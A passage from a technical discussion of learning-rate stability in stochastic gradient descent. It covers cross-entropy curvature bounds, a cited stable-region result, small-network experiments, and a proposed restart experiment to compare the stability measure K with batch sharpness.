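This bound approaches zero as t grows for any fixed η. But for large η it grows in proportion to η, so it does not show that the largest learning rates are the fastest.

Two properties of the loss prevent runaway growth in the error. The gradient is bounded, so steps do not keep growing with the error as they do under squared error. The curvature also shrinks as the fit improves. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss on one example is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, and this never exceeds the loss. The trace estimate of K is therefore at most ηL/(2B) and goes to zero with the loss.

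SGD can leave the stable region after entering it, because a single batch may raise the loss. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that such exits become less likely as the loss falls, and that the run returns within a bounded number of steps with high probability. Their stable region is very conservative. For η = 100, B = 10, D = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, it requires a loss below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the trace estimate of K is below 1 for losses under 0.2, and ηλ_max is below 2 for losses under 0.02.

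The results extend to two-layer networks with fixed output weights, but only if the slope of the activation function stays between 1/(1 + γ) and 1. At γ = 0.1, the slope must be between 0.91 and 1, which makes the network almost linear. In experiments with a two-layer network on MNIST and an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, the loss fell unevenly, and larger learning rates reduced it faster. The experiments did not measure K or batch sharpness, so they do not show whether either predicts the spikes. They do suggest a possible reason why the ImageNet networks could train with an estimated K above 1, which is that training with cross-entropy can pass a local stability limit and recover.

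### An experiment to separate the two measures

One could use the restart test to choose between K and batch sharpness by applying it where their predictions differ. A suitable case is a small network trained with squared error on about 100 examples, a few of which have much larger gradients than the rest. At this size, one can also compute the exact stochastic edge for the current kernel to check whether any failure of K comes from its approximations or from changes in the kernel.

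At each checkpoint, K and batch sharpness give two different predictions for the highest stable learning rate. One would restart training at rates below, between and above these predictions, with enough repetitions to catch rare spikes, and record the rate at which spikes begin. If most runs remain stable until batch sharpness reaches 2/η but a few spike as soon as K exceeds 1, the two measures describe different kinds of stability.

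A second version would change the targets at the saved point, using batches of more than one example. New targets change the residuals, and therefore batch sharpness, but not the kernel or K. The changes in the residuals should be small, so that the kernel does not shift much before the result is clear. If the learning rate at which spikes begin changes with the targets, batch sharpness is the better predictor; otherwise K is.
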